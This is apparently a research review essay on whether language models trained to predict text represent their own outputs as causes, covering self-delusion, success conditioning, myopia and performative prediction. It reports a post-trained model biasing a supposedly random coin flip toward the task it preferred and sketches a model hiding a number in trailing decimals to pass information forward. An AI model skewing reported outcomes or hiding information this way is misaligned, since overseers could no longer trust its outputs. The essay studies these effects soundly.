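# Do language models trained to predict text represent their own causal influence?

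## What it would mean for a predictor to represent its own influence

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of existing text, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The network did not write that text, and its predictions cannot change it. When people use the trained model, however, it writes text that readers act on, and each token it produces becomes part of the text it continues from. The question is whether a network trained only to predict other people's text contains any representation of itself as a cause.

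A visitor to a small town asks a chatbot where to eat on a Tuesday. The chatbot recommends Rosa's and predicts a quiet evening there, because Rosa's has always been quiet on Tuesdays. It gives the same answer to two hundred other visitors, and by eight o'clock Rosa's has no free table. Everything in the training text about Rosa's was true, but the forecast was wrong because the chatbot's recommendations filled the restaurant. A system that took its own recommendations into account could have predicted the crowd.

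### Predicting text and producing it

The term "next-token prediction" covers two procedures, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) insist on distinguishing in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The first, teacher forcing, is used in training. At every position the model receives the true preceding tokens x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, and training adjusts the model to raise log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the log-probability of the true next token, summed over the whole text. The second, autoregressive sampling, is used in generation, where there is no true text to supply. A program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model conditions on its own earlier samples.

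Suppose a travel blog in the training data reads "We ate at Rosa's, and the next morning", but after "We ate at" the model puts most of its probability on "Luigi's". Training shifts the probabilities toward "Rosa's", and the next prediction uses "Rosa's" as context whatever the model guessed. During generation, the model would probably have written "Luigi's" and continued the story from a dinner there.

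A common complaint about language models is that small errors add up during generation. If a model errs on 1% of tokens, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan worry more about training. They trained a Transformer and a Mamba model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named goal at the end of one arm. Teacher forcing shows the network the earlier steps of the correct path, so after the first step it can find each next node by looking it up in the list of edges. This look-up was enough to fit most of the answer, and the networks failed to learn the first step, which requires looking ahead.

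A base model is a network that has had only predictive training. Developers can get a crude assistant from one by having it continue a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). Commercial assistants also go through post-training, usually in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. RL therefore usually trains on text the model has just produced (on-policy text), while SFT and DPO typically train on text prepared in advance (off-policy text).

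### Looking inside

A language model processes its input in layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity off the activations. For instance, a probe might use the activations at the end of the visitor's question to predict whether the reply will name Rosa's or Luigi's. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs and watching how the output changes. Patching means replacing some activations with those from another run, such as a conversation in which the visitor asked for pizza, to find out which activations are responsible for the difference in output.

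### Five abilities that are easy to run together

A causal self-model is a system's internal representation of its own outputs as causes of what it later receives or of what happens in the world. People who discuss "self-awareness" in machines tend to mix this up with four other abilities, none of which guarantees a causal self-model.

A chatbot can describe itself correctly. If the visitor asks whether it has eaten at Rosa's, it answers that it is a language model and does not eat. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, quote ChatGPT explaining that its "I" is a linguistic convention, and note that OpenAI had fine-tuned the underlying model, GPT-4, to reduce unwanted behaviour. Training text also contains many articles about what language models are. A true statement a chatbot makes about itself can therefore be a fact it learned, like the capital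 of France. Such statements are not always true. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar.

Recognising one's own text means identifying its author, which doesn't require understanding the text's consequences. The chatbot might recognise an old recommendation to Rosa as its own, just as a good enough reader could recognise anybody's writing. The pseudonymous researcher janus gave GPT-4's base model one forum comment by the blogger Gwern, followed by a cue for the author's name, and the model assigned about 92% probability to Gwern. The researcher suggests that a model might identify itself in the same way while generating text.

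As for the text still to come, the chatbot's activations may already determine before the first word of the reply that it will name Rosa's, or they may leave that open. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with the game of twenty questions. A dialogue agent asked to think of an object need not pick one. It can give answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model, does tend to settle on a topic before its first word. Even so, an early representation of "Rosa's" might be only a forecast, like one the model would make of any other writer's next sentence.

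Access to one's own states and dispositions covers reports such as "I was torn between two restaurants" or "I tend to recommend Italian food". The source of such a report matters as much as its truth. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests for "privileged access", a model's ability to explain its own internal workings better than explainers built from other models can. Verbal explanations are weak evidence by themselves, because they often sound plausible while omitting the factors that determined the answer. A model can also have some control over an internal state that does not show in its output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey instructed Claude models to think about a word or not to. The word's representation was stronger when the models were told to think about it, and in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 it faded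 to baseline by the final layer, where it had effectively no influence on the output.

None of this yet puts the crowd at Rosa's into the model. For that, the activations must represent that the recommendation will send people there, and they must tie the effect to the model's own output. The tie is easy to overlook. A base model continuing a story in which a famous critic praises a trattoria may well fill the trattoria with customers. It can do so with a perfectly good representation of what critics cause and none of what it causes itself. (Whether a system should treat its own recommendation as evidence about Rosa's or as an intervention, a variable set from outside, is a further question.)

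The crowd also came from two hundred conversations. To predict it, one copy of the chatbot would need some representation of what the other copies were recommending, and it is not obvious that the chatbot's "I" includes those copies. Shanahan and colleagues record ChatGPT explaining that its "I" sometimes refers to the instance in the conversation and sometimes to ChatGPT as a whole. A single copy also has a smaller effect on its own conversation. After it names Rosa's, it must continue a conversation in which Rosa's has come up. A representation of that effect would also count as a causal self-model, though a minimal one.

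### Three tests

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an internal variable a self-representation. The variable must be readable, meaning that a linear probe can recover it. It must be causal, which Ye defines as improving prediction of the changes the system itself produced. For a language model, the natural counterpart is that changing the variable changes the model's behaviour. Finally, the variable must persist without outside support.

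Readability is the easiest of these to establish and the weakest evidence. A probe is trained separately from the network, so it can pick up information in the activations that no later layer uses. Researchers usually try to guard against this by keeping probes small and linear, on the reasoning in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that the much larger network could extract anything so simple a probe can. But this shows only that the network could use the information, not that it does. The same problem arises in studies of the brain. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised the object. *Use and usability* (2026) doubts that even well-formatted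 information counts as a representation if it reaches no other part of the system. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also urge caution about what to infer from the mere presence of information in a network.

For example, Asvin G. and Lindsey found that two quantities are easy to decode from the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Output entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and surprise measures how improbable the latest token was according to the model's preceding prediction. They then steered the model toward the activation patterns typical of twenty levels of entropy, from 0 to 0.93 nats (a unit of information based on natural logarithms). If the model used this representation to set its confidence, its output entropy should have moved about as far as the target did, but it moved by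 only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. Steering along the surprise patterns over a comparable range shifted output entropy by roughly the full amount, a difference that decoding alone would not have revealed.

Interventions can also mislead, because a system reacts to being disturbed. Hu and colleagues cite zebra finches, which stop singing at once when one brain region is acutely silenced but recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. Similarly, when researchers knock out a language model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, later components partly compensate. A change in output after patching therefore shows that a component matters in that setting, but doesn't show what the component does.

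A network can also use information about its own influence when a probe can't reliably read that information from its internal state. Ye studied a small recurrent network of 192 units that predicts a fluctuating signal and whose actions shift one channel of that signal. The network learned to compensate for its actions when predicting. A probe for whether the network had recently acted detected only 12.3% of the cases in which it had, even after training designed to make the network encode this information.

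To test persistence, Ye used an extra training signal to make the network encode whether it was acting at that moment. A classifier reading the network's state detected this with 95.3% accuracy, against 91.9% for a control network whose "actions" were statistically matched noise. Ye then removed the signal, froze the weights and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was still 94.9% for the acting network but fell to 53.9%, close to guessing, for the control. Ye concludes that a self-representation lasts when it is useful for prediction. However, the acting network computes its actions from the same state that the classifier reads, so that state may contain some information about the actions by construction, which may explain part of the gap.

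Persistence must be adapted for a chatbot, because its weights normally stay fixed in use and by default it carries no state from one conversation to the next. A sensible version is to test whether the representation appears when nothing in the prompt supplies it. If the operator's instructions state that the chatbot's recommendations fill restaurants, a probe will probably find that idea in the activations, but that result won't be evidence of what the model learned in training.

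### Simulators and personas

The best-known answer to where, if anywhere, a base model would have such a representation comes from janus, who in 2022 described these models as simulators. A simulator in this sense is a rule for continuing text that can run any character the text calls for but is not itself any of them. Shanahan and colleagues compare a dialogue agent built on a simulator to a performer in improvised theatre. The agent maintains a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows it as the conversation goes on. The characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, but on this account the simulator has none.

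In the restaurant example, the account allows the network to simulate a concierge who talks and plans like someone whose recommendations fill tables. The network would then represent the concierge's influence. It need not represent that it is producing the concierge's words, and predictive training has no evident way to reward it for representing this.

Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge limits to their account. If a dialogue agent has an email account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and the difference between acting and playing at acting starts to look moot. They also restrict the account to base models and allow that fine-tuning may break down the distinction between simulator and character. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* raises a different objection, that even pure prediction affects the world. If a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people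 repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next training run reinforces whatever computation produced it. Reviews by the diners whom the chatbot sent to Rosa's could enter the next training corpus in the same way. This is a causal loop, but it can exist without any model representing it.

Marks and colleagues extend the simulator idea to assistants. Under their persona selection model, pre-training teaches the network to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users then mostly interact with. Part of their evidence is that post-trained models reuse internal features from pre-training. For example, one direction in activation space separates Assistant-like from un-Assistant-like behaviour. This direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

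Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is, including whether all goal-directed behaviour in an assistant belongs to the Assistant character. The competing views range from the network being a neutral engine, like an operating system running a program, to its being an alien agent (a "shoggoth", after the fictional monster) wearing the Assistant as a mask. In an experiment that bears directly on influence, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks on a coin flip, a dice problem if heads and a plan for poisoning a city's water if tails, and the text breaks off just before the result. Continuing the user's sentence, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, the post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave even odds. The model could be choosing the token because of the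 task that will follow, or the Assistant's preferences could be biasing its prediction of the user's coin flip. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle much between the competing views.

Asvin G. and Lindsey propose a larger change, from simulation to what they call enaction. Post-training typically adjusts only the Assistant's turns, often for task success rather than likelihood, so the network may stop treating the Assistant as one character among many. It may come to represent the Assistant's words as actions that its own internal states determine and that shape its later inputs. They expect such a model to recognise its own earlier text, continue it with more confidence, and form firmer plans about what it will write. If they are right, a post-trained chatbot could represent recommending Rosa's as something it is doing, while its base model could at most represent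 a concierge doing it.

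## Treating one's own output as evidence or as an intervention

A restaurant critic's recommendation of Rosa's is evidence that the restaurant is good, because the critic has eaten there. A network trained on thousands of reviews learns to make this inference. Suppose a chatbot built on this network gives Rosa's and Luigi's equal probability and samples "Rosa's". If the network treats its own recommendation like a critic's, it will infer that Rosa's is good and confidently praise the food, even though it chose Rosa's over Luigi's at random.

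Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion: a system takes its own action as evidence about the world.

### One choice between two boxes

Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Here θ is the box with the prize, a is the box somebody opens, and o is what that box contains. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert learns where it is and always opens that box. A model then trains on many records of the expert's games, which leave out θ.

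The model is faultless as a predictor. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box probability 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize was in box 1 and predicts a prize with probability 1, which is always right when the expert chose the box.

When the model chooses instead, it has no information about where the prize is. It samples a box from its own prediction, so it picks box 1 half the time. If it then updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it again infers θ = 1 and predicts the prize with probability 1. It would be just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. The true chance is 1/2, so in half of its games the model finds a frog, to which it had assigned probability zero.

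The source of the error is θ, which influences both the expert's choice and the outcome. Statisticians call a common cause like this a confounder. The expert's choice depends on θ and so carries information about it, while the model's choice does not. Causal theory marks the difference with the do-operator: do(a) means that something sets a from outside, which cuts a off from its usual causes. The choice then leaves the belief about the boxes where it was:

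P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

The predicted chance of a prize is the average over the two positions, 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, which is correct. In general, once the box is open, the two ways of updating are these (∝ means "proportional to"):

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The intervention removes the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way if θ were true, so the model doesn't learn about θ from its own choice of action. It keeps the last factor, so the model still learns from what it finds in the box.

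The right update depends on the causal order. If a host waits for the player to name a box and then hides the prize there, the choice causes θ, and naming box 1 puts the prize in box 1. The records of this game would look exactly like the expert's, so a network could fit them perfectly and still lack what it needs to work out the effect of its own choice. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training alone doesn't fill this gap. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) trained transformers on data from a known causal graph and found that they did not learn to rely only on the earlier tokens that caused the one they were predicting, even when causes always came before effects in the training data. The experiment did not involve text that the model had generated itself.

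### Twenty choices in a row

The damage grows over a sequence of choices. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed slot machine whose best arm pays out 75% of the time and whose other arms pay out 25% of the time. An expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model initially assigns each arm a 1/5 probability of being the best.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, its belief that arm 3 is best falls from 20% to about 8%, because the loss divides the odds by three. If it conditions on the pull, the belief rises to 33%, because it also counts the choice of arm 3 as evidence, and the expert would have been six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. Each losing pull then doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm, which makes the model more likely to pull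 it again.

In three sample games of twenty rounds each, the conditioning model found the best arm in only one. In another, it pulled the same wrong arm nineteen times and won five times. The intervening model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each game. Three games prove little by themselves, but the arithmetic explains these results.

To act well over a sequence, a model should draw its next action from

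P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁), …, do(aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

with past actions as interventions and past observations as ordinary evidence. There is an easy way to do it. Draw a guess at θ from the current beliefs, act as the expert would if the guess were true, and then update on the result alone. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for balancing exploration against exploitation. Under broad conditions it converges to the expert's behaviour.

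A chatbot's actions and observations are both tokens. Let θ be what human writers knew but the model can't see, such as the menu, or the writer's mood or intentions. If the user writes the first and third words and the model writes the second, the model should leave out the second word's contribution, P(x₂ | θ, x₁), when it infers θ. Standard sampling doesn't leave it out. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food bot that announces cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction to tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again when asked the next question.

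The problem disappears when the model can see θ before it acts, because there is then no hidden confounder and conditioning gives the same answer as intervening. It also becomes negligible when the observations reveal the task. If the customer pastes in the menu, for example, one stray sentence about cheeseburgers hardly matters. The error is serious when the prompt is ambiguous and the model cannot look anything up.

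### Teaching a network the difference

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy with two kinds of error signal. For observations they use factual teaching, in which the network predicts the next observation and receives a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the one that occurred.

The network learns to act through counterfactual teaching. It predicts the expert's next action, samples an action from that prediction, and carries it out. The expert, who knows θ and has followed the game, then reveals what they would have done at that point. The penalty is −log of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action. The network's own action earns neither reward nor penalty, but it enters the history and the game continues.

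This works because the network chose without seeing θ. In the two-box game it opens box 1 and finds a frog half the time, so training teaches it that its own choice says nothing about where the prize is. (Nervous systems may handle a similar problem with efference copies, internal copies of motor commands.)

The remedy requires an expert on call throughout training. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the expert. Once the network picks an action the demonstrator didn't, the record no longer shows what would have happened next. A different record that starts with the network's action may come from a game with a different θ, so adding more recordings doesn't help. Language adds another difficulty because any token might come from the user or from the model. Three binary tokens allow 8 possible histories, but 64 if the network must also keep track of who produced each one.

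Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, argue for a fix that doesn't require an expert. They call the error auto-suggestive delusion and illustrate it with a trader who knows which way a stock will move. A model that sees only the trades and the profits learns that every trade makes money. When the model trades, it is guessing, but it still predicts a profit. The fix is to train the model on records of its own trades and their real gains and losses. Because those trades were guesses, the frequency of profit after "buy" in the new data is exactly P(profit | do(buy)), so ordinary prediction gives the right answer.

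The outcomes do have to be real. Ortega and colleagues point out that if a model's text goes onto the web and into the next training corpus with no outcome attached, retraining only confirms the delusion.

Douglas and colleagues tested the fix on a small transformer that learned to open a padlock with 15 switches by watching experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five varied, so the model could learn only the ten fixed settings. Because the experts never needed a second try, the model predicted that the lock would open after one pass through the switches. The researchers scored how far this prediction was from the true chance, with zero meaning perfect agreement. Fine-tuning the model on its own games cut the score from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training improved its predictions much more than its play.

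Such a correction does not show that the network has a causal self-model. Every action in the new records is the network's own, so it can learn the right predictions without internally marking which actions it took. It needs such a mark, or an equivalent, only when a history contains both its own actions and other people's, and the two call for different treatment. Chats are histories of this kind, and although chat software labels the turns, the labels help only if training has taught the network to discount the text labeled as its own.

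### Predicting a worse player than oneself

The hidden variable can also be the identity of the player. Douglas and colleagues call the resulting fault predictor-policy incoherence (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Their example is a game in which a player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose.

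A model trained on players who choose cards at random, then made to produce a winner's moves, starts with a diamond only a third of the time. This is because a diamond start wins 1/4 of the time among random players and a heart start 1/2, so a third of the winners started with a diamond. Yet the model would be certain to win after a diamond start, because every winner who started that way played two more diamonds, and the model would do the same. Its opening move suits a player who will choose the next two cards at random, although the model will choose them well.

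This fault bears more directly on self-representation than the frog example does. The model correctly predicts the players in its data but does not use the fact that it will be the one playing.

Retraining the model on its own winning games also helps here. The next version starts with a diamond half the time, the one after that two thirds of the time, and the one after that four fifths, so the odds double with every round. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges to an optimal policy in any game of finite length with finitely many states and actions, provided the first model gives every action some probability. The training data changes until the typical player in it plays like the model, so the network never has to represent that it will play well.

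They also trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and conditioned it on winning. Moving first against a random opponent, it scored 0.71 on average, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. After two rounds of fine-tuning on its own games, it scored 0.83, but their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit, but the experiment is better evidence that fine-tuning helps than that it helps for the proposed reason.

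### Luck and control

Conditioning on success causes a related confusion when the environment is random. The Decision Transformer, a 2021 sequence model, learns from recorded episodes labelled with their return, the total reward. An operator specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that usually accompany it.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this goes wrong with a choice among three options. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble. The recorded players chose each option equally often, so among the episodes with a reward of exactly 1, two thirds came from the safe option and one third from the second option when it won. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages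 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, rather than the 1 it would get by always choosing the safe option. More data would not help, because selecting only the wins discards the gamble's losses.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how conditioning on a high return generally favours actions with a chance of very high returns over actions with a high average return. Ortega and colleagues connect this pattern to self-delusion. Setting a goal is an action, and conditioning on it gives the model false information about hidden variables, here the outcome of the gamble.

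Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably achieve a goal only if learning that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to each action. A high return doesn't meet this condition, since it suggests good luck. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help a second network predict the environment's next state. It then labels every episode with the average return of its group and conditions on that average. On the gambling task, ESPER scored 1.0, against −0.02 for ordinary conditioning on returns. The scores were 0.99 against 0.80 in Connect Four and 0.81 against 0.57 in the puzzle game 2048. The maximum on each task is 1.0. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly trains the policy to separate what its actions control from what they don't.

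Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that imitating successful episodes never lowers the chance of success. The gambling example is consistent with this. Success there means getting exactly 1, which the recorded players did half the time and the conditioned model does five times in six. The model's average is still negative because getting exactly 1 is a poor proxy for doing well on average.

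Russo also shows that the gain can be very small. Suppose players choose at random between two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the winners' choices raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, about 1% of the possible gain. In general, the relative gain depends on how much the chance of success varies with the action taken, which Russo calls action-influence. So this kind of training is sensitive to the model's influence, but it doesn't require the model to represent that influence.

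Developers often collect a model's good answers and fine-tune it on them, which is a form of success conditioning. Whether luck affects this training depends on the task. Russo treats text generation as deterministic, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so there are no lucky draws to imitate. Paster and colleagues list having a conversation among the tasks with real randomness. Russo's description fits writing a proof, which involves no luck after each token is chosen, but it doesn't fit conversation. A chatbot that recommends Rosa's may earn five stars because the visitor happened to get the last free table.

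### What current models do with their own earlier statements

Douglas and colleagues suggest what self-delusion would look like in a language model. A model that can't identify a paper's author samples "Maxwell", then continues as if Maxwell were the author. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a model first gave a piece of its reasoning 16% probability, then treated it as nearly certain once it was in the text. But human writers usually stay consistent with what they have written, so a model might stick to Maxwell merely because it is predicting that consistency.

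Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, ran a sharper test by varying who appeared to have made the statement. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spatial reasoning problems together with a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 37% on average when the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and by 39% when the user suggested it. On controversial claims, the models abandoned their usual stance in 28% of responses when the opposite stance appeared as their own earlier reply, 18% when it came from the user, and under 5% when it came from neither. So these models give their apparent past statements about as much weight as someone else's, or more, whereas a system that treated its own output as an intervention would give them none.

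That standard is a little harsh, though. An ideal reasoner gains nothing from its past conclusions because it still has all the evidence behind them. But a language model may have reached an earlier answer through a long calculation that it can no longer see, in which case the answer is useful as a record of that work. This is a plausible reason to rely on an earlier answer to a geometry problem, but a much less plausible one when the answer is a bare "yes" to whether employers should be allowed to monitor their staff.

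The hidden variable a model infers from its earlier text may also be the kind of writer who produced it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but size didn't help them handle the planted errors. Even Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect after a clean history, got worse as the errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were producing the most likely continuation, and that errors in the record make further errors likely. This resembles the card game, with the model predicting a worse player than it needs to be. The experiment doesn't test the same errors under another speaker's name, so it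 can't show that it matters whose errors they are.

The effect also occurs in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied four models, including GPT-5.2, and found that errors and habits of style carried over from earlier replies. In one case, a model switched clustering methods at the user's request but kept a setting that suited only the old method, which introduced a bug. Responses were often as good with one-sentence summaries of the earlier replies as with the full transcript.

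Sometimes a model is right to condition on what it has said. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a single "Yes" or "No" in a model's own earlier turn and measured how it shifted the answer to a different question about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess physically demanding?" The inserted answer shifted the next one in all 22 open models. In each model, removing a single direction in the activations, shared across topics, left at most 17% of the effect. But in the main version of the test, the prompt had the model play a randomly chosen adult taking a survey. The prompt doesn't specify who this adult is, so the first answer helps determine that. A model's words can determine what its character believes, but not outside facts such as what is on a menu. A network that doesn't distinguish these cases will treat its earlier words the same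 way in both.

Three of Armstrong's models were base models with instruction-tuned counterparts, which gives a direct but narrow view of the effects of post-training. The inserted answer shifted the next one by a similar amount before and after tuning in Qwen2.5-7B, by more after tuning in Qwen3-4B, and by less after tuning in Mistral-7B. The direction of the shift changed more consistently. A "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 63% to 93% of question pairs in the base models, but in only 44% to 52% in the tuned models. Post-training changed how the models responded to their earlier answers but did not make them ignore those answers.

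Asvin G. and Lindsey found a different change in Llama-3.1-70B. The base model's predictions were about equally spread out whether the preceding text was its own or another model's, while the post-trained model was markedly more confident after its own text. A model that responds differently to its own text has part of what it would need to discount that text as evidence. But greater confidence isn't discounting, and it may only mean that the model is good at predicting itself.

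The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what is in the model's context during training. Nam and colleagues found that ordinary training of small open models, with rewards for correct answers, did little to protect them from wrong answers placed in their earlier turns. When the researchers also planted such errors in the training prompts, accuracy under these conditions was 43% higher than with ordinary training. This fits the analysis by Douglas and colleagues, since a network can learn how weak its earlier answers are as evidence only if training includes those answers and their real consequences. But the gains did not reliably carry over to repeated attempts at a problem, where the earlier mistakes were the model's own.

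The most encouraging result comes from the running-sum test, where Qwen3 models set to reason at length before answering were just as accurate after a history consisting entirely of errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text toward succeeding at the task, or that the models may work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. If the second explanation is right, these models avoid the error by ignoring their past output, which doesn't require understanding where that output came from. Reasoning first does not always help, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasoned before answering in the tests by Nam and colleagues and still lost accuracy when a wrong answer appeared as its own.

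## Whether predictive training rewards a model for representing its influence

Reinforcement learning on a model's own mistakes can teach it how little to trust its earlier answers. A base model has had no such training, and there is an argument that predicting text does not reward it for representing its own influence. The training text exists before the network predicts it, so no prediction can change it. Under teacher forcing, the network's guesses also never become its input. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, favours only changes that lower the loss, which is the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability. Representing the effects of its outputs would not lower the loss, because the outputs have no effects during training. Asvin G. and Lindsey start from this argument and describe the pretrained network as a passive observer.

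Training a network for accuracy with gradient descent doesn't teach it to steer documents toward passages it can predict easily, as a comment on *Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* explains. Each update only makes the token that actually came next more likely, and the procedure never compares the documents that different predictions would have led to.

### Easy text and hard text

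A discussion under the essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* includes an example with two predictions in a row. Adding numbers to it makes the difference clear. Suppose every training document consists of two tokens. The first is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second is always the same token after a 0, and one of four equally likely tokens after a 1. The network already predicts the second token as well as possible, and q is the probability it gives to 0 as the first token. The loss on a token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the network gave it.

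On fixed training text, the expected cost of a document is

−½ log₂ q − ½ log₂(1 − q) + ½ × 0 + ½ × 2

The last two terms are the loss on the second token, and they add up to 1 bit whatever q is. The network can therefore reduce only its loss on the first token, which is lowest when it gives 0 its true probability of 0.5.

Now let the network write the first token itself, while the world supplies the second by the same rule as before. A 0 now occurs with probability q, so the expected cost is

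−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) + (1 − q) × 2

The best strategy is to write 0 every time, which brings the cost down to nothing.

| Probability given to 0 | Cost on fixed text (bits) | Cost on the network's own samples (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 4.33 | 0.10 |

So steering toward easy text lowers the network's loss when its own samples are scored, but makes its predictions less accurate when they aren't. Training on its own samples doesn't necessarily teach the network to steer, though. Suppose the program samples a first token and then applies the ordinary update, as if that token had come from a document. Each 0 pushes q up and each 1 pushes it down, and these changes cancel exactly on average, so q wanders without any tendency to favour 0. To favour 0, the update would have to reinforce the first token according to how much it reduces the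 loss on the second, as reinforcement learning does.

### Three kinds of myopia

The essay separates three properties that people call myopia. A cognitively myopic model does no computation about the future. A value-myopic model's only goal is to make its next prediction accurate. A consequence-blind model chooses its outputs without regard to their effects. Pretraining on human text is myopic only in this last sense.

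Thinking about the future often helps a language model predict the next token, so the model isn't cognitively myopic. For example, predicting a strong player's next chess move is easier if the model works out how the opponent could reply. The model isn't value-myopic either, because later positions in a transformer read the activations computed at earlier positions, so training adjusts the earlier computation to help with later predictions too. A network with limited capacity will give up some accuracy on the next token if that improves accuracy on later tokens by more. In the informal experiments that the essay mentions, blocking this kind of adjustment hurt larger models more.

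Some writers use "myopic" on its own to mean consequence-blind, which causes confusion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on using predictors safely, calls a predictor myopic if it makes the best prediction it can for each output and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. A language model can be myopic in this sense and still prepare for later tokens.

Preparation of this kind qualifies the claim that nothing the network produces in training becomes its input, because its activations become input, though its guesses don't. In an example from the same discussion, the network has to write the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. The part that writes the second answer is too weak to compute it from scratch, but it could add 55 to the ninth number, 34. The part that writes the first answer could help by writing "55.0000000000034", which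 hides the 34 in the decimals.

Training on fixed text never produces this trick. The true document contains "55", so the extra digits would reduce accuracy, and the second part reads the true "55" whatever the first part outputs. But the network can carry 34 forward in activations that both parts share, without reducing accuracy. Predictive training therefore rewards one computation for its effect on another, but only along a path that bypasses the output. The network doesn't have to represent this effect, because the weights can make an early computation useful later without any activation that represents its later usefulness.

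### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The training text is fixed within a single training run, but not necessarily across several runs, because training corpora now contain text written by earlier models and by people who acted on what those models told them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of predictions that influence their targets. In one of its examples, a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains on the results, the new model learns the higher default rate as a fact about such customers. The records may not include any information showing that the bank's predictions helped cause that rate.

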